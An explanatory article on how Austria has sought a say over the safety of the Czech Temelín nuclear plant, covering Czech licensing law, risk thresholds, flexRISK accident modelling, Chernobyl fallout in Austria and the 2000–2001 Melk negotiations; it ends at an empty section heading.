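# Nuclear risk across borders and the neighbouring state's say in licensing

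## Who decides how safe a reactor must be?

A nuclear power plant needs a licence, which is legal permission from the state where it stands to build or operate it. When public authorities grant the licence, they also decide the acceptable risk, which is the level of danger that may remain once the required safety measures are in place. Wind and water can carry radioactive material from a severe accident across a border, so the decision also affects people who did not elect that state's government. Neighbouring states (here, any state that an accident could affect, with or without a common border) have tried to influence such decisions through negotiation, lawsuits, challenges to subsidies and treaty rights to consultation, and Austria has tried all four.

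Austria's longest nuclear dispute concerns Temelín, a Czech plant 50 km from the Austrian border. Czechoslovakia authorised the plant in 1985, and trial operation began in October 2000, as the European Court of Justice recorded in *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009). The operator is ČEZ, an electricity company majority-owned by the Czech state. Austrian law forbids building nuclear power stations. People in northern Austria therefore live with a risk that their own lawmakers have ruled out at home and that another country's authorities have accepted.

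### What a licence settles

The Czech Parliament's *Atomic Act* (2016) requires an operator to get a separate licence to choose a site, to build, to load fuel and start the reactor for the first time, to generate power for the first time, to operate, and to carry out each phase of dismantling. The State Office for Nuclear Safety (SÚJB), the Czech regulator, issues all of these licences and attaches conditions. An operating licence normally has no end date, but SÚJB must cancel it if the holder seriously fails in its duties or no longer meets the conditions.

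No reactor is free of risk. The fuel holds a large stock of radioactive material and keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so safety depends on cooling systems and physical barriers. Engineers can make it very unlikely that all of these fail together, but they cannot make it impossible, so requiring zero risk would in practice mean banning reactors. Czech law instead requires operators to keep the risk as low as they reasonably can, given current technical knowledge and "economic and societal aspects". They may carry out only activities whose benefits to society and individuals outweigh the risk, and they must consider whether a technique without nuclear energy could give comparable results.

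Weighing benefit against risk is harder to defend when some people get the benefit and others bear the risk. The six Czech reactors, two of them at Temelín, supplied about 35% of the country's electricity, according to a May 2022 Nuclear Engineering International report on the new permit for Temelín's second unit. Austrians near the border get little of that benefit directly. The 2016 Act does not exclude harm abroad from the comparison, but it does not set how much that harm should count either. A Czech applicant and a Czech regulator make the comparison.

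### From "safe enough" to a number

Regulators apply dose limits to normal operation. Doses are usually measured in millisieverts (mSv), and most people receive two or three mSv a year from natural background radiation. The EU limits a member of the public to a further 1 mSv a year from all licensed practices combined.

Accidents need another method, because a dose limit means little without specifying how often that dose may occur. Analysts list the faults that could start an accident, estimate how often each will happen, and multiply by the chance that the safety systems fail to stop it. Suppose they expect a pipe to break once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling to fail once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The two failures will coincide about once in a million years if they are independent, but more often if an earthquake could cause both. The analysts then estimate how much radioactive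 material would escape and what dose it would give a hypothetical person outside the fence, allowing for wind and weather.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the figures against which its inspectors compare the results. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The same logic gives a scale for accidents at a single facility, with rarer accidents permitted to do more harm:

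| Dose to a person off the site | Unacceptable if more frequent than | ONR seeks no further improvement if rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | once a year | once in 100 years |
| 1–10 mSv | once in 10 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 10–100 mSv | once in 100 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100–1,000 mSv | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| over 1,000 mSv | once in 10,000 years | once in a million years |

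For accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more, on or off the site, the corresponding levels are once in 100,000 years and once in 10 million years. Over 60 years of operation, the upper level amounts to a chance of about 1 in 1,700 and the lower one to about 1 in 170,000. ONR also expects designers to show that accidents with a large or early release are either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. Neighbouring states have most reason to fear a large release, which ONR defines as one that would require protective action without limit in time or area.

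These levels have no legal force of their own. The legal duty in Britain is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the levels to decide where to look most closely. An old plant whose risk exceeds an "unacceptable" level may continue to operate for a time if its operator can show that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk.

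A critic abroad can therefore object to either the calculation or the threshold. The analysts may have left out a fault, or assumed that faults were independent when they were not, and better evidence can in principle resolve that objection. But a critic may accept that a disaster will happen no more than once in 100,000 years and still think this too often for people who gain nothing from the plant. More engineering analysis won't settle that objection, because the threshold is a judgement about what a society should tolerate, and each state makes it for itself.

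International law leaves each state to decide how safe its reactors must be. All EU member states belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty. Under the articles that the European Court of Justice quotes, each party must set up a regulator, prohibit operation without a licence, and keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. But those articles refer to "national" safety requirements and dose limits.

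### Who takes part, and whom they answer to

The 2020 renewal of Temelín 1's operating permit shows how few participants the final step can have. SÚJB, the regulator, explained in *CEZ submitted an application for a new permit to operate Unit 1* (2020) that ČEZ had applied on 25 March and that it had six months to decide. SÚJB (2020) issued the permit on 25 September. By then its inspectors and outside experts had evaluated more than 163,000 pages of documents, and the inspectors had made over 200 visits to the plant in three years. The permit became final when ČEZ waived its right to appeal.

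Under the 2016 Act, the applicant is the only party to the licensing procedure, so nobody else's consent was necessary. Czech families living beside the cooling towers had no more standing in that procedure than families in Linz, Austria. An amended version of the Act has applied since January 2026, according to nlfnorm.cz's *Applicable Czech legislation for selected nuclear power facilities*.

The Czech family does have influence elsewhere. Its members elect the parliament that writes the Atomic Act and, indirectly, the government that shapes energy policy and controls the majority stake in ČEZ. SÚJB noted in *The Czech Republic National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022) that licensing is separate from the other permits a plant needs. The public takes part mainly through one of those other procedures, the environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely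 effects on which people may comment before permission is granted. Courts can check whether officials followed the law, but they do not usually set a safer threshold of their own. Parliament, government, regulator and operator all answer, directly or indirectly, to Czech voters or Czech law. People in Austria can embarrass or bargain with them but have no power to remove them.

The question also does not come up often. The permits for Temelín 1 and 2 run indefinitely. The reactors must pass a safety review every ten years to keep their licences, and ČEZ wants to run both for at least 60 years, as World Nuclear News reported in *Temelín 2 clear for longer operation*. A neighbour that missed its chance to have a say at the start may wait a long time for another formal decision.

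### Two European rules

Both countries belong to the EU, but the EU has no body that licenses reactors, in large part because of two rules.

Under Article 194(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009, EU energy legislation may not affect a member state's right to decide how to exploit its energy resources, which energy sources to use and how to structure its supply. Environmental measures that significantly affect the choice of sources are an exception, but governments must adopt them unanimously, so any pro-nuclear state can block a phase-out. The article also protects Austria, since no majority can use energy legislation to make it build a reactor. However, the article is a limit on EU lawmakers and does not by itself determine what a state owes the people across its border.

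The other rule comes from the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created the European Atomic Energy Community. Article 1 gives the Community the task of creating the conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Article 2 requires it to facilitate investment and to set uniform safety standards for workers and the public, so the same treaty covers both promotion and protection. Austria accepted the treaty when it joined the EU in 1995. According to Sebastian Wolf's *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* (2011), governments have never amended it in substance because they disagree so sharply about nuclear power.

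Euratom gives outsiders some influence over national decisions. The European Commission drafts basic standards for radiation protection, including maximum doses, and the Council of member governments adopts them by qualified majority. Any state may ask for a revision. Before a state disposes of radioactive waste, which in practice includes a plant's discharges, it must send the Commission enough data to judge whether contamination could reach another member state's water, soil or air. The Commission assessed modifications at Temelín in this way and found no contamination abroad that would matter for health, either in normal operation or after an accident. It gave an opinion but did not issue the licence.

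The European Court of Justice held in 2002 that Euratom had the power to create an authorisation system which member states would have to apply. The Commission then used that ruling to propose two ambitious directives. According to Wolf, the Council left them unadopted for years and in 2009 accepted a much weaker directive on nuclear safety. The gap in European rules therefore exists partly because governments wanted to decide reactor safety themselves.

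Wolf found three positions in the Temelín dispute on whose safety standard should count when two member states disagree. The province of Upper Austria wanted Austrian standards to apply because Austrian land was exposed. The Commission and the Czech, French and Polish governments held that compliance with European standards was enough. An adviser to the Court argued that Austrian judges could examine the Czech authorisation but had to weigh Czech benefits and European rules along with Austrian fears. Wolf objects that the first position neglects Czech interests altogether and that the second overrides the settled wish of most Austrians. Both objections seem fair, which is why the dispute did not end with a finding about which standard was stricter.

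### Austria's refusal

Austria's opposition to nuclear power is older than Temelín. In 1978 voters narrowly rejected the start-up of a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, and parliament then prohibited nuclear power by ordinary law. The plant never ran, though some politicians and business leaders hoped to revive it until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread fallout over Austria and hardened public opinion. In 1999 parliament gave the prohibition constitutional rank, so a simple majority can no longer repeal it. Austrians remain far warier of nuclear power than Czechs are, but their ban applies only in Austria and has no legal effect on Temelín.

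### Four degrees of say

Demands for "a say" can mean very different things, which matters for judging what Austria later won. The weakest form is a right to information, where the neighbour learns what the licensing state is doing, perhaps early enough to prepare for an accident, but has no right to a reply. SÚJB reports that the Czech Republic, under agreements with Austria and Germany, informs the two countries' regulators about its nuclear installations in border regions at annual meetings and in writing.

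Consultation adds a right to comment before the decision and a duty on the licensing state to consider the comments. Officials can still reject an objection, though they may have to explain why. Consultation can improve or delay a project and expose a weak safety argument, but the licensing state still makes the final judgement about acceptable risk.

A neighbouring state has a binding say when its position has legal weight in the result. It might vote in a joint body, or be able to enforce agreed safety conditions in court. Austria has something like this over the general rules, since its government votes on Euratom's basic standards in the Council, and these apply at Temelín. But it can be outvoted, and it has no comparable vote on whether a particular reactor should run.

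A veto lets one neighbour stop the project alone. It is the strongest protection for people exposed to the risk, but a general right of veto would give every state control over its neighbours' energy supply. Neither Article 194(2) nor the Euratom Treaty gives Austria a veto over a Czech plant. Upper Austria sought something close to a veto in 2001, when it asked a court in Linz to order ČEZ to end any actual or potential nuisance from Temelín's radiation. Wolf records that it justified the request partly by saying it had been unable to take part in the authorisation.

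## How much risk does a reactor impose across a border?

The risk a reactor imposes on a neighbouring country depends on how often a large release of radioactive material occurs, how much escapes, and where the weather carries it. Computer models can trace where the material would go fairly well. The frequency of large releases is much less certain, and so is the source term, which is the amount and kind of radioactive material that analysts assume will escape. Austria and its neighbours disagree mainly about these two estimates, and changing either one can change the estimated risk a hundredfold.

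### From the reactor to the neighbour

If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and gives off the elements that vaporise most easily, including xenon, iodine and caesium. The containment, a concrete and steel shell, should hold these in, so a large release needs a second failure. The containment may break, or the material may bypass it, for instance through a burst tube in a steam generator, where radioactive cooling water runs next to pipes that lead outside.

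Xenon is a noble gas and disperses without settling. Most of the caesium and much of the iodine stick to fine particles and can travel for days. In dry weather little of this reaches the ground, but rain can wash out up to a thousand times as much, so a wet valley hundreds of kilometres away may be more contaminated than a dry one near the plant. Plumes also change direction. *flexRISK* (Seibert, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) simulated a release at Krümmel, near Hamburg, in which the cloud drifted east to the Polish border, came back past the plant to the Dutch coast, then turned back across Hamburg. Without a reliable forecast, an evacuation could send people into the plume's path.

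People receive a dose from the passing cloud, the air they breathe, the ground and food. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, but it passes quickly from grass to cow's milk and collects in the thyroid, which makes it most dangerous to small children. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and stays in the soil. Scientists usually report deposits in thousands of becquerels per square metre (kBq/m²), where one becquerel (Bq) is one atomic decay per second.

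### What Chernobyl left in Austria

The Chernobyl cloud reached eastern Austria, about 1,000 km away, on 29 April 1986, three days after the explosion. The amount of fallout each region received depended largely on rain as the cloud passed, according to the Austrian Agency for Health and Food Safety's *environmental monitoring 2024*. The weather left Austria harder hit than other Central European countries, as Environment Agency Austria's *35 years since the Chernobyl reactor accident* (2021) records, although several of them are closer to Chernobyl.

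*Contamination of Austrian soil with caesium-137* (Bossew, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports an average of 21.0 kBq/m², of which 18.7 came from Chernobyl and 2.3 from nuclear weapons tests. The highest values were close to 200. About 2% of the caesium-137 that escaped from Chernobyl fell on Austria. Soviet and later authorities gave people a right to resettle where deposits exceeded 185 kBq/m² and gave priority to resettling people from areas above 1,480, so Austria's most contaminated spots only just reached the lower threshold. According to the Styrian Government's *Strahlen*, only Ukraine, Belarus, Russia and parts of Scandinavia had places above 200.

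Most of the adult dose came from food. Seibert and colleagues reproduce an Austrian government assessment from 1988, with doses in mSv for the first year:

| Source of dose | Adults | Babies fed on milk |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from outside the body | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Breathing | 0.025 | 0.42 |
| Iodine in food | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Caesium in food | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Other material in food | 0.006 | not given |
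| Total | 0.57 | 1.29 |

Adults received another 0.18 mSv in the second year. The average added dose was well below natural background radiation. Radiation protection agencies commonly estimate the health effect by assuming a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv, with risk proportional to dose down to zero. On that assumption, 0.75 mSv over two years means about one death per 27,000 people, or a few hundred in a population of 7.6 million. Nobody could detect so few deaths among those from ordinary cancers, and many specialists distrust the assumption at doses this low.

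Austria reduced the doses by setting strict limits on contaminated food and banning farmers from feeding animals fresh fodder. Babies who drank cow's milk still received thyroid doses of around 10 mSv from iodine, and up to about 14 mSv in the worst-affected areas. The iodine was gone within months, but about 40% of the caesium-137 remains after 40 years. Wild mushrooms from the most contaminated areas can still exceed the legal limit, according to AGES's *Cäsium-137 in Österreichs Umwelt*.

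Chernobyl's very large release, 1,000 km away, led to a harvest season of restrictions in Austria and a small radiation dose per person. The Czech nuclear plant at Temelín is much closer, 50 km from the Austrian border.

### What flexRISK modelled

Between 2009 and 2012, Seibert and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of a severe accident at each European reactor. The Austrian Climate and Energy Fund paid for the project, flexRISK, and one of its stated aims was to support Austrian decision-makers in their efforts for nuclear safety in Europe. The project's sponsor therefore had a side in the dispute, but the team published its assumptions for each reactor, so others can check them.

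The database covered 228 power reactors, of which 183 were operating in March 2012. For each one, the team chose a single severe accident with a large release and a "not too small" probability. They then simulated the release in 2,788 real weather situations from 1995 and 2000–2009 and calculated deposits and doses across the continent. The table shows their assumptions for some of the reactors, with caesium-137 in petabecquerels (PBq, a million billion becquerels). For comparison, Chernobyl released about 80 PBq, judging by the Austrian soil figures.

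| Reactor | Share of the core's caesium released | Caesium-137 released (PBq) | Assumed frequency per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temelín 1 and 2 | 20% | 51 | once in 71,000 years |
| Dukovany 1 to 4 (Czech Republic) | 65% | 76 | once in 91,000 years |
| Isar 2 (Germany, since closed) | 20% | 99 | once in a billion years |
| VVER-1200 (newer Russian design) | 20% | 54 | once in 10 million years |
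| Flamanville 3 (newer French design) | 35% | 174 | once in 26 million years |

After an accident at one of the neighbouring plants, doses in Austria would exceed the country's thresholds for protective measures in 5% to 25% of weather situations. For one Dukovany reactor, the chance of a first-year dose above 25 mSv was 13% at the Austrian location most likely to receive a high dose. The chance of a first-year dose above 250 mSv there, formerly Austria's threshold for measures such as evacuation, was 2.4%. All these percentages assume that an accident has already happened.

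Single cases can be far worse. With the weather of 3 March 1995, a release at Dukovany would have given infants in part of Lower Austria up to 1,900 mSv from contaminated ground in 30 days. Austria's threshold for temporary relocation is 30 mSv. All of these doses exclude exposure through food, which supplied three-quarters of the adult dose after Chernobyl, because the team could not model farming and food controls in enough detail.

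Distance gives less protection than one might expect. For Tihange in Belgium, chosen as a typical inland site, contamination would exceed 1,480 kBq/m², the Soviet priority level for resettlement, in 5% of cases at 75 km and 1% at almost 300 km. Mountains give more protection. The risk falls by a factor of ten or more between the northern edge of the Alps and their centre, so Tyrol is much safer than the lowlands near the Czech and Slovak borders.

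When the team included accident frequencies, the Czech plants ranked as the largest source of risk to Austria, followed by those in Slovakia and Hungary. This ranking is less certain than the weather results because it assumes that a large release is thousands of times more likely at a Soviet-designed plant than at the best German ones. When the researchers narrowed that gap as a test, the risk in western Europe rose sharply and Soviet designs no longer dominated the map. They claim accuracy no better than a factor of ten and concede that their results do not strictly show nuclear risk, since they considered only one accident per reactor. For Temelín they had to use a 2003 safety analysis, which divided possible releases into 20 categories and did not reflect later changes to the plant.

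More recently SCK CEN, the Belgian nuclear research centre, used the same dispersion model to study how accidents at Ukraine's four nuclear plants could affect western Europe. It ran 6,000 simulations, covering 500 release times, three kinds of material and each of the four sites. One example used a fictitious release of 1 PBq of caesium-137 from the Rivne plant. Deposits rise in proportion to the release, so anyone can scale the result to the release they find credible. Two governments could in principle agree on how the weather would spread the material, and disagree only about how much the reactor might release.

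### A worked example

Take two reactors that run for 60 years each, or 120 reactor-years in total. If the chance of a large release is *f* per reactor-year, the chance of getting through all 120 without one is (1 − *f*)^120, and the chance of at least one large release is

1 − (1 − *f*)^120.

For the neighbour, this is multiplied by the chance that the weather carries the material across the border. The table uses flexRISK's range of 5% to 25% for that chance and three values of *f*.

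| *f* per reactor-year | At least one large release in 60 years | Release that also triggers protective measures in Austria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (a design target) | 0.012% | 0.0006% to 0.003% |
| 1.4 in 100,000 (flexRISK's value for Temelín) | 0.17% | 0.008% to 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 (a rough historical rate) | 1.2% | 0.06% to 0.3% |

With the design target and the more favourable weather figure, the neighbour's risk is about 1 in 170,000 over the plant's lifetime. With the historical rate and the less favourable weather figure, it is about 1 in 340. Most of that difference comes from *f*, since the weather accounts for only a factor of five.

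This example is simplified. It treats the two reactors as independent, but a flood or power cut can disable several reactors at once, as happened to three at Fukushima in 2011. For a given *f*, this makes at least one release somewhat less likely and a release from both reactors much more likely. The weather percentages also apply to flexRISK's large source terms, and a smaller release would reach the thresholds less often. "Protective measures" may mean no more than iodine tablets for children, which Austria recommends at an expected thyroid dose of 10 mSv and Germany at 50 mSv.

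### Where the rival frequencies come from

The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 5,000, because three units released material at Fukushima. Seibert and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2013, using fewer reactor-years, and concluded that the calculated frequencies might be too low, though they called the evidence statistically weak.

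An estimate based on two events in 20,000 reactor-years is weak, because the true rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year (95% range). Operators and regulators have a more basic objection: the average covers reactors with little in common. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and it had no full containment. Fukushima stood on a coast behind a sea wall that was too low for the tsunami. Temelín has a different type of reactor with a containment and is far from any sea. Plants have also added equipment and procedures after each accident, so the rate for 1970 to 2011 should overstate today's rate.

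This argument is a good reason not to treat 1 in 10,000 as a measured risk for Temelín, but it does not establish that the risk is 1 in a million. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a design meets that target would take about three million reactor-years without a large release, or some 7,000 years for the present world fleet. The low figures come from analyses that multiply failure rates together, and critics doubt that analysts have thought of everything that can fail.

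Seibert and colleagues point out that every severe accident so far followed a sequence that nobody had foreseen. Some safety analyses cover only faults inside the plant and leave out earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. Ageing and human error are hard to quantify, and there is no defensible way to estimate the frequency of sabotage or acts of war, such as the Russian seizure of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022. The team considers the analyses useful for comparing weak points within a plant, but would not take the overall probability at face value.

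For an existing plant such as Temelín, a value between the extremes seems most defensible. One candidate is flexRISK's own figure of once in 71,000 years per reactor. That is more frequent than once in 100,000 years, the level Britain's regulator treats as unacceptable for accidents that eventually kill 100 people or more. But the figure is based on an analysis that is now more than 20 years old, and the plant may well have improved since.

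### Source terms and "practical elimination"

The two sides also disagree about how much would escape. The Austrian Institute of Ecology, a partner in flexRISK, described the project's scenarios as "realistic but worst case". A licensing authority usually wants to know whether the safety systems work, so its reference accident may include a melted core but an intact containment. Finland, for instance, has long required new plants to keep the caesium-137 released in a severe accident below 0.1 PBq. The release in flexRISK's Temelín scenario is about 500 times that limit. A field that would receive 1,480 kBq/m² in the flexRISK scenario would receive about 3 kBq/m² from a release at the Finnish limit, close to what weapons tests left in Austrian soil.

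Different source terms suit different purposes. Emergency planners need to know how severe an accident could be, while a regulator comparing designs needs a case that a design can pass or fail. The choice also affects the parties' interests, because an applicant gains from a source term too small to affect the neighbouring country, and a government that opposes nuclear power gains from one large enough to do so.

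Designers of new reactors justify the smaller source term by claiming "practical elimination" of large releases. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition requires the accident to be physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely, but sets no numerical limit. For each way a containment could fail early, such as a hydrogen explosion or a melt-through under high pressure, designers provide a specific defence. They may burn off hydrogen before it builds up, add valves that relieve the pressure, or build a basin to catch and cool molten fuel. If the regulator accepts the case, the applicant can leave those accidents out of the source term it uses to assess effects abroad.

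Despite its name, the claim is usually about probability, because few of these accidents are physically impossible. In FlexRISK, Seibert and colleagues assumed the same kind of accident for the newer VVER-1200 as for Temelín, a burst steam generator tube that bypasses the containment, but with a probability 140 times lower. The amount of caesium released hardly changed. So even people who accept that new reactors are much safer can disagree about whether a neighbour should be shown the consequences of an accident that is still possible. This dispute has resurfaced over the small reactor planned at Temelín.

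The critics seem right on this point. Even when a very low probability is a good reason to accept a risk, it is a poor reason to omit the consequences from a document meant to inform the people exposed. An applicant could publish both the large release and its estimated frequency, with the evidence for each, and let readers judge. Operators may reasonably fear that the public will look at the map and ignore the frequency, but that worry applies equally to people living beside the plant.

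### Benefits that cross the border

Some of the benefit crosses the border too. Austria and the Czech Republic trade electricity on a linked European market, so output from Temelín tends to lower prices in both countries and can keep Austrian homes supplied on a windless winter evening. Austrian suppliers buy certificates that let them label their power as nuclear-free, but the certificates do not change where the electricity comes from.

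The plant also avoids emissions. Two reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each produce roughly 15 million megawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from lignite, the brown coal that Czech power stations burn, would emit about 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and generating it from gas would emit about 6 million. For comparison, Austria emits somewhat under 70 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year from all sources. Austrians share the climate benefit with the rest of the world, but they gain more directly from cleaner air, since smoke from coal plants crosses borders in normal operation. An opponent can reply that the avoided emissions would be smaller if wind and solar power replaced the plant instead. That argument is stronger against a new reactor than against one already running.

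As a rough calculation, suppose a release reaching Austria would cause €100 billion of damage there, leaving aside who would pay. With two reactors and the harsher weather figure, the expected cost is €50,000 a year at the design target, €700,000 at flexRISK's frequency and €5 million at the historical rate. Austria uses about 70 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so a price cut of ten cents per megawatt-hour would save its consumers €7 million, though Austrian power producers would lose part of that in revenue. On these assumptions, Temelín's benefit to Austria could exceed its expected cost.

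Few Austrians would find that persuasive, and they need not be misjudging the probabilities. Even if a small yearly saving outweighs, on average, a slight chance of losing part of the country for decades, people may reasonably refuse the exchange, especially if nobody asked them. The gains are also spread more widely than the losses, since lower prices reach every household in Austria, while the worst contamination in flexRISK's simulated Czech accidents falls mainly on the north and east.

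## What did Austria gain by bargaining over Temelín?

When Temelín started up in 2000, the Czech Republic was trying to join the EU, and Austria, already a member, could hold up its entry. Austria used that power to get its experts into the plant's safety reviews and to get written promises from the Czech Republic. Austria did not stop the reactors, and no court gained the power to enforce the promises.

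### A Soviet design with American controls

Czechoslovakia decided in 1980 to build four Soviet-designed VVER-1000 reactors at Temelín, according to a history of the project in Nuclear Engineering International. Work on the buildings began in February 1986, nine months before the construction licence was issued. After communist rule ended in 1989, the authorities reconsidered whether the country needed so much power and carried out new safety analyses. They kept two of the four reactors and hired the American company Westinghouse to supply fuel and replace the main safety instruments and controls.

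Temelín's mix of Soviet design and Western equipment gave both sides an argument. The Western equipment removed known weaknesses, but somebody had to show that the parts worked together. In October 2000 WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, called the upgrade the most comprehensive that any VVER-1000 had received. WENRA expected Temelín to become about as safe as reactors then running in Western Europe if Czech engineers resolved a few remaining issues. The European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) quotes this assessment. Much of the later argument was about the unresolved issues.

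### Blockades and the energy chapter

On 9 October 2000 the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, ignored an appeal from the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, to postpone Temelín's start-up. The plant went online the next day, according to *Austrian protests against Czech nuclear plant*, and Austria's foreign minister, Benita Ferrero-Waldner, said her country would not let the EU close the energy chapter of the Czech negotiations.

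A country that wanted to join the EU had to negotiate 31 policy areas, or chapters, and a chapter could close only if every member government agreed. Austria could therefore block a chapter by itself. It could also take the dispute to other governments. Schüssel raised it with EU leaders at Biarritz within a week, as Agence Europe reported in *Schuessel draws Biarritz Summit's attention to refusal of Czech authorities to discuss* (2000).

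Austrian protesters blocked roads at the Czech border. The Czech foreign minister, Jan Kavan, warned that a meeting between Zeman and Schüssel planned for 31 October would not take place if the blockades resumed. Agence Europe's *Verheugen Kavan meeting clarifies positions on Temelin power station* adds that Prague could also ask the Commission to intervene, because its existing agreement with the EU provided for the gradual free movement of goods. Both governments had reason to negotiate, since the Czechs wanted the roads kept open and a chapter of their EU accession talks closed, and Austria wanted its safety concerns heard.

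### The Melk Protocol

Zeman and Schüssel reached a deal on 12 December 2000 in Melk, Austria, after nearly seven hours of talks mediated by Günter Verheugen, the EU commissioner for enlargement. The Czech side accepted new safety and environmental studies and an early-warning system, and promised not to begin commercial operation until the studies were complete (RFE/RL, 2000). The accord also called for an end to the blockades.

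The promise about commercial operation delayed the plant less than it might appear, because Temelín 1 was still being tested and the tests continued during the reviews. Nuclear Engineering International expected the reviews to finish in May 2001. By November the Czech regulator, SÚJB, had let the reactor go up to 90% of full power, so it could produce electricity on a large scale without being in "commercial operation". Its longest interruptions came from technical faults, including a leaking pump that stopped it for a month that autumn.

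The Melk agreement also provided for an environmental impact assessment of the entire plant, which experts covered in a report to the Austrian government, *Bericht an die Österreichische Bundesregierung zur Gesamt-UVP Temelin* (2001). Because the plant already existed, the assessment could affect its safety measures but was unlikely to affect the decision to build it. The Austrian experts still drew up their own list of what the assessment should cover, and they examined severe accidents and the cost of alternatives to the plant.

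The Czech government set up a commission for the assessment in January 2001 and admitted observers from Austria, Germany and the European Commission. It discussed public hearings in both countries. The Czech side also announced that its foreign ministry's website would carry a presentation on the consequences of severe accidents. Austrians could thus comment on the plant even though they had no standing in its licensing procedure.

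### The dispute over pipes and valves

Austria raised 29 issues for the safety review. Czech, Austrian and Commission experts discussed them between February and May 2001, in meetings that included a visit to Temelín. A team of 13 from the International Atomic Energy Agency also spent three weeks at the plant checking how its staff ran it. The Commission's task was to help the two sides talk, and it had no mandate to judge whether the plant was safe.

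One of the hardest disagreements concerned the pipes that carry steam from the reactor building to the turbine and return water to the steam generators. They run side by side for about 20 metres at a height of 28.8 metres above ground. The steam and water are under high pressure, so a pipe that breaks can whip about and break its neighbours. If several steam pipes broke at once, the reactor would cool very quickly. In this type of reactor, colder water speeds up the chain reaction, and sudden cooling also strains the steel vessel that holds the fuel.

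The Czech engineers answered that stresses in the pipes were very low. They had assumed that breaks could occur only at certain welds, had fitted restraints there, and had inspected the equipment in January 2001. The European Commission considered that more evidence was "obviously needed" on the case where several pipes break. The Czech side then announced that it would further study what could damage the pipes, improve ultrasonic inspections, and argue for treating a break in this section as practically excluded. The Austrian experts still disagreed. This dispute resembles the one over "practical elimination", but it concerns a pipe instead of a containment.

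Austria had support on this point from a working party of the EU Council that had reviewed nuclear safety in all the candidate countries. The working party put the pipes at Temelín in its highest priority class and asked for a safety case that met practices widely applied in the EU. Representatives of the member governments endorsed its report in June 2001.

The other prominent dispute was about the valves that open to relieve pressure in the steam pipes. They normally handle steam, but if a steam generator tube bursts, they may have to pass a mixture of steam and radioactive water. If a valve then stuck open, it would allow the kind of containment bypass that flexRISK later assumed for Temelín. Austria wanted proof that the valves could handle the mixture, and additional valves in front of them that could shut off the flow.

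No manufacturer had tested Temelín's exact valves for this purpose. Engineers had tested similar ones, including relief valves for the Slovak plant at Mochovce, and used an American standard to extend the results to Temelín's. SÚJB accepted this for the relief valves and saw no need for additional shut-off valves. The companies kept the detailed test data confidential, so Austrian experts could not fully check the claim. The Council working party asked the Czech Republic to complete the demonstration, but with less urgency than for the pipes.

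Other issues ranged from earthquakes to the supply of cooling water:

| Subject | Austrian concern | Czech answer | Result in July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | No full analysis before start-up of whether sudden cooling could crack it | Cautious operating limits would suffice for at least five years | Full analysis due within five years; Austria still objected |
| Inspection for cracks | Ultrasonic methods not yet proven for this plant | Factory tests had excluded dangerous defects | Proven methods promised; Austria not fully satisfied |
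| Earthquakes | Actual danger might exceed the assumed level | More documents to come | Workshop planned for later that year |
| Hydrogen | An explosion might break the containment | 22 devices to remove hydrogen; analysis found only local burning | Left to bilateral talks |
| Emergency cooling water | 500 m³, against 950–1,900 m³ in Western plants | 936 m³ when other available water is counted | Closed |

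Austria also asked for details of possible radioactive releases. This was one of its strongest requests, because it needed the data to plan emergency protection on its own territory, whatever one thinks of nuclear power. The Czech side replied that countries did not usually review each other's operating documents, and that outsiders might misunderstand them. It did present its accident calculations at a workshop in April, but some Austrian experts found the source terms (the estimated releases) too imprecise to use.

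### What the Commission concluded

In its July 2001 paper, the Commission listed nine issues as closed, left ten to regular bilateral meetings, and referred the other ten, including the pipes and valves, to "appropriate instances" for further review. It called the outcome positive on all 29, although several of the paper's summaries record that Austria still disagreed. The Commission was trying to complete the EU's enlargement, so it had a reason to present the dispute as nearly over.

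An issue could be closed without a change to the plant. In one case Austria feared that loose insulation could clog the screens through which emergency cooling water flows. ČEZ had already improved the insulation and screens, and it agreed to consider automatic controls to help the operators. The Czech side later decided alone that another system would complicate the plant without much benefit. That may have been a sound engineering decision, and the issue still counted as closed.

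Austrian experts had also questioned Czech licensing procedures. A footnote in the paper objects that Western countries generally accept the principle that the national authority alone is responsible for licensing. So the Commission was willing to help Austria obtain explanations, but it did not accept that a neighbour should take part in licensing.

### The Brussels conclusions

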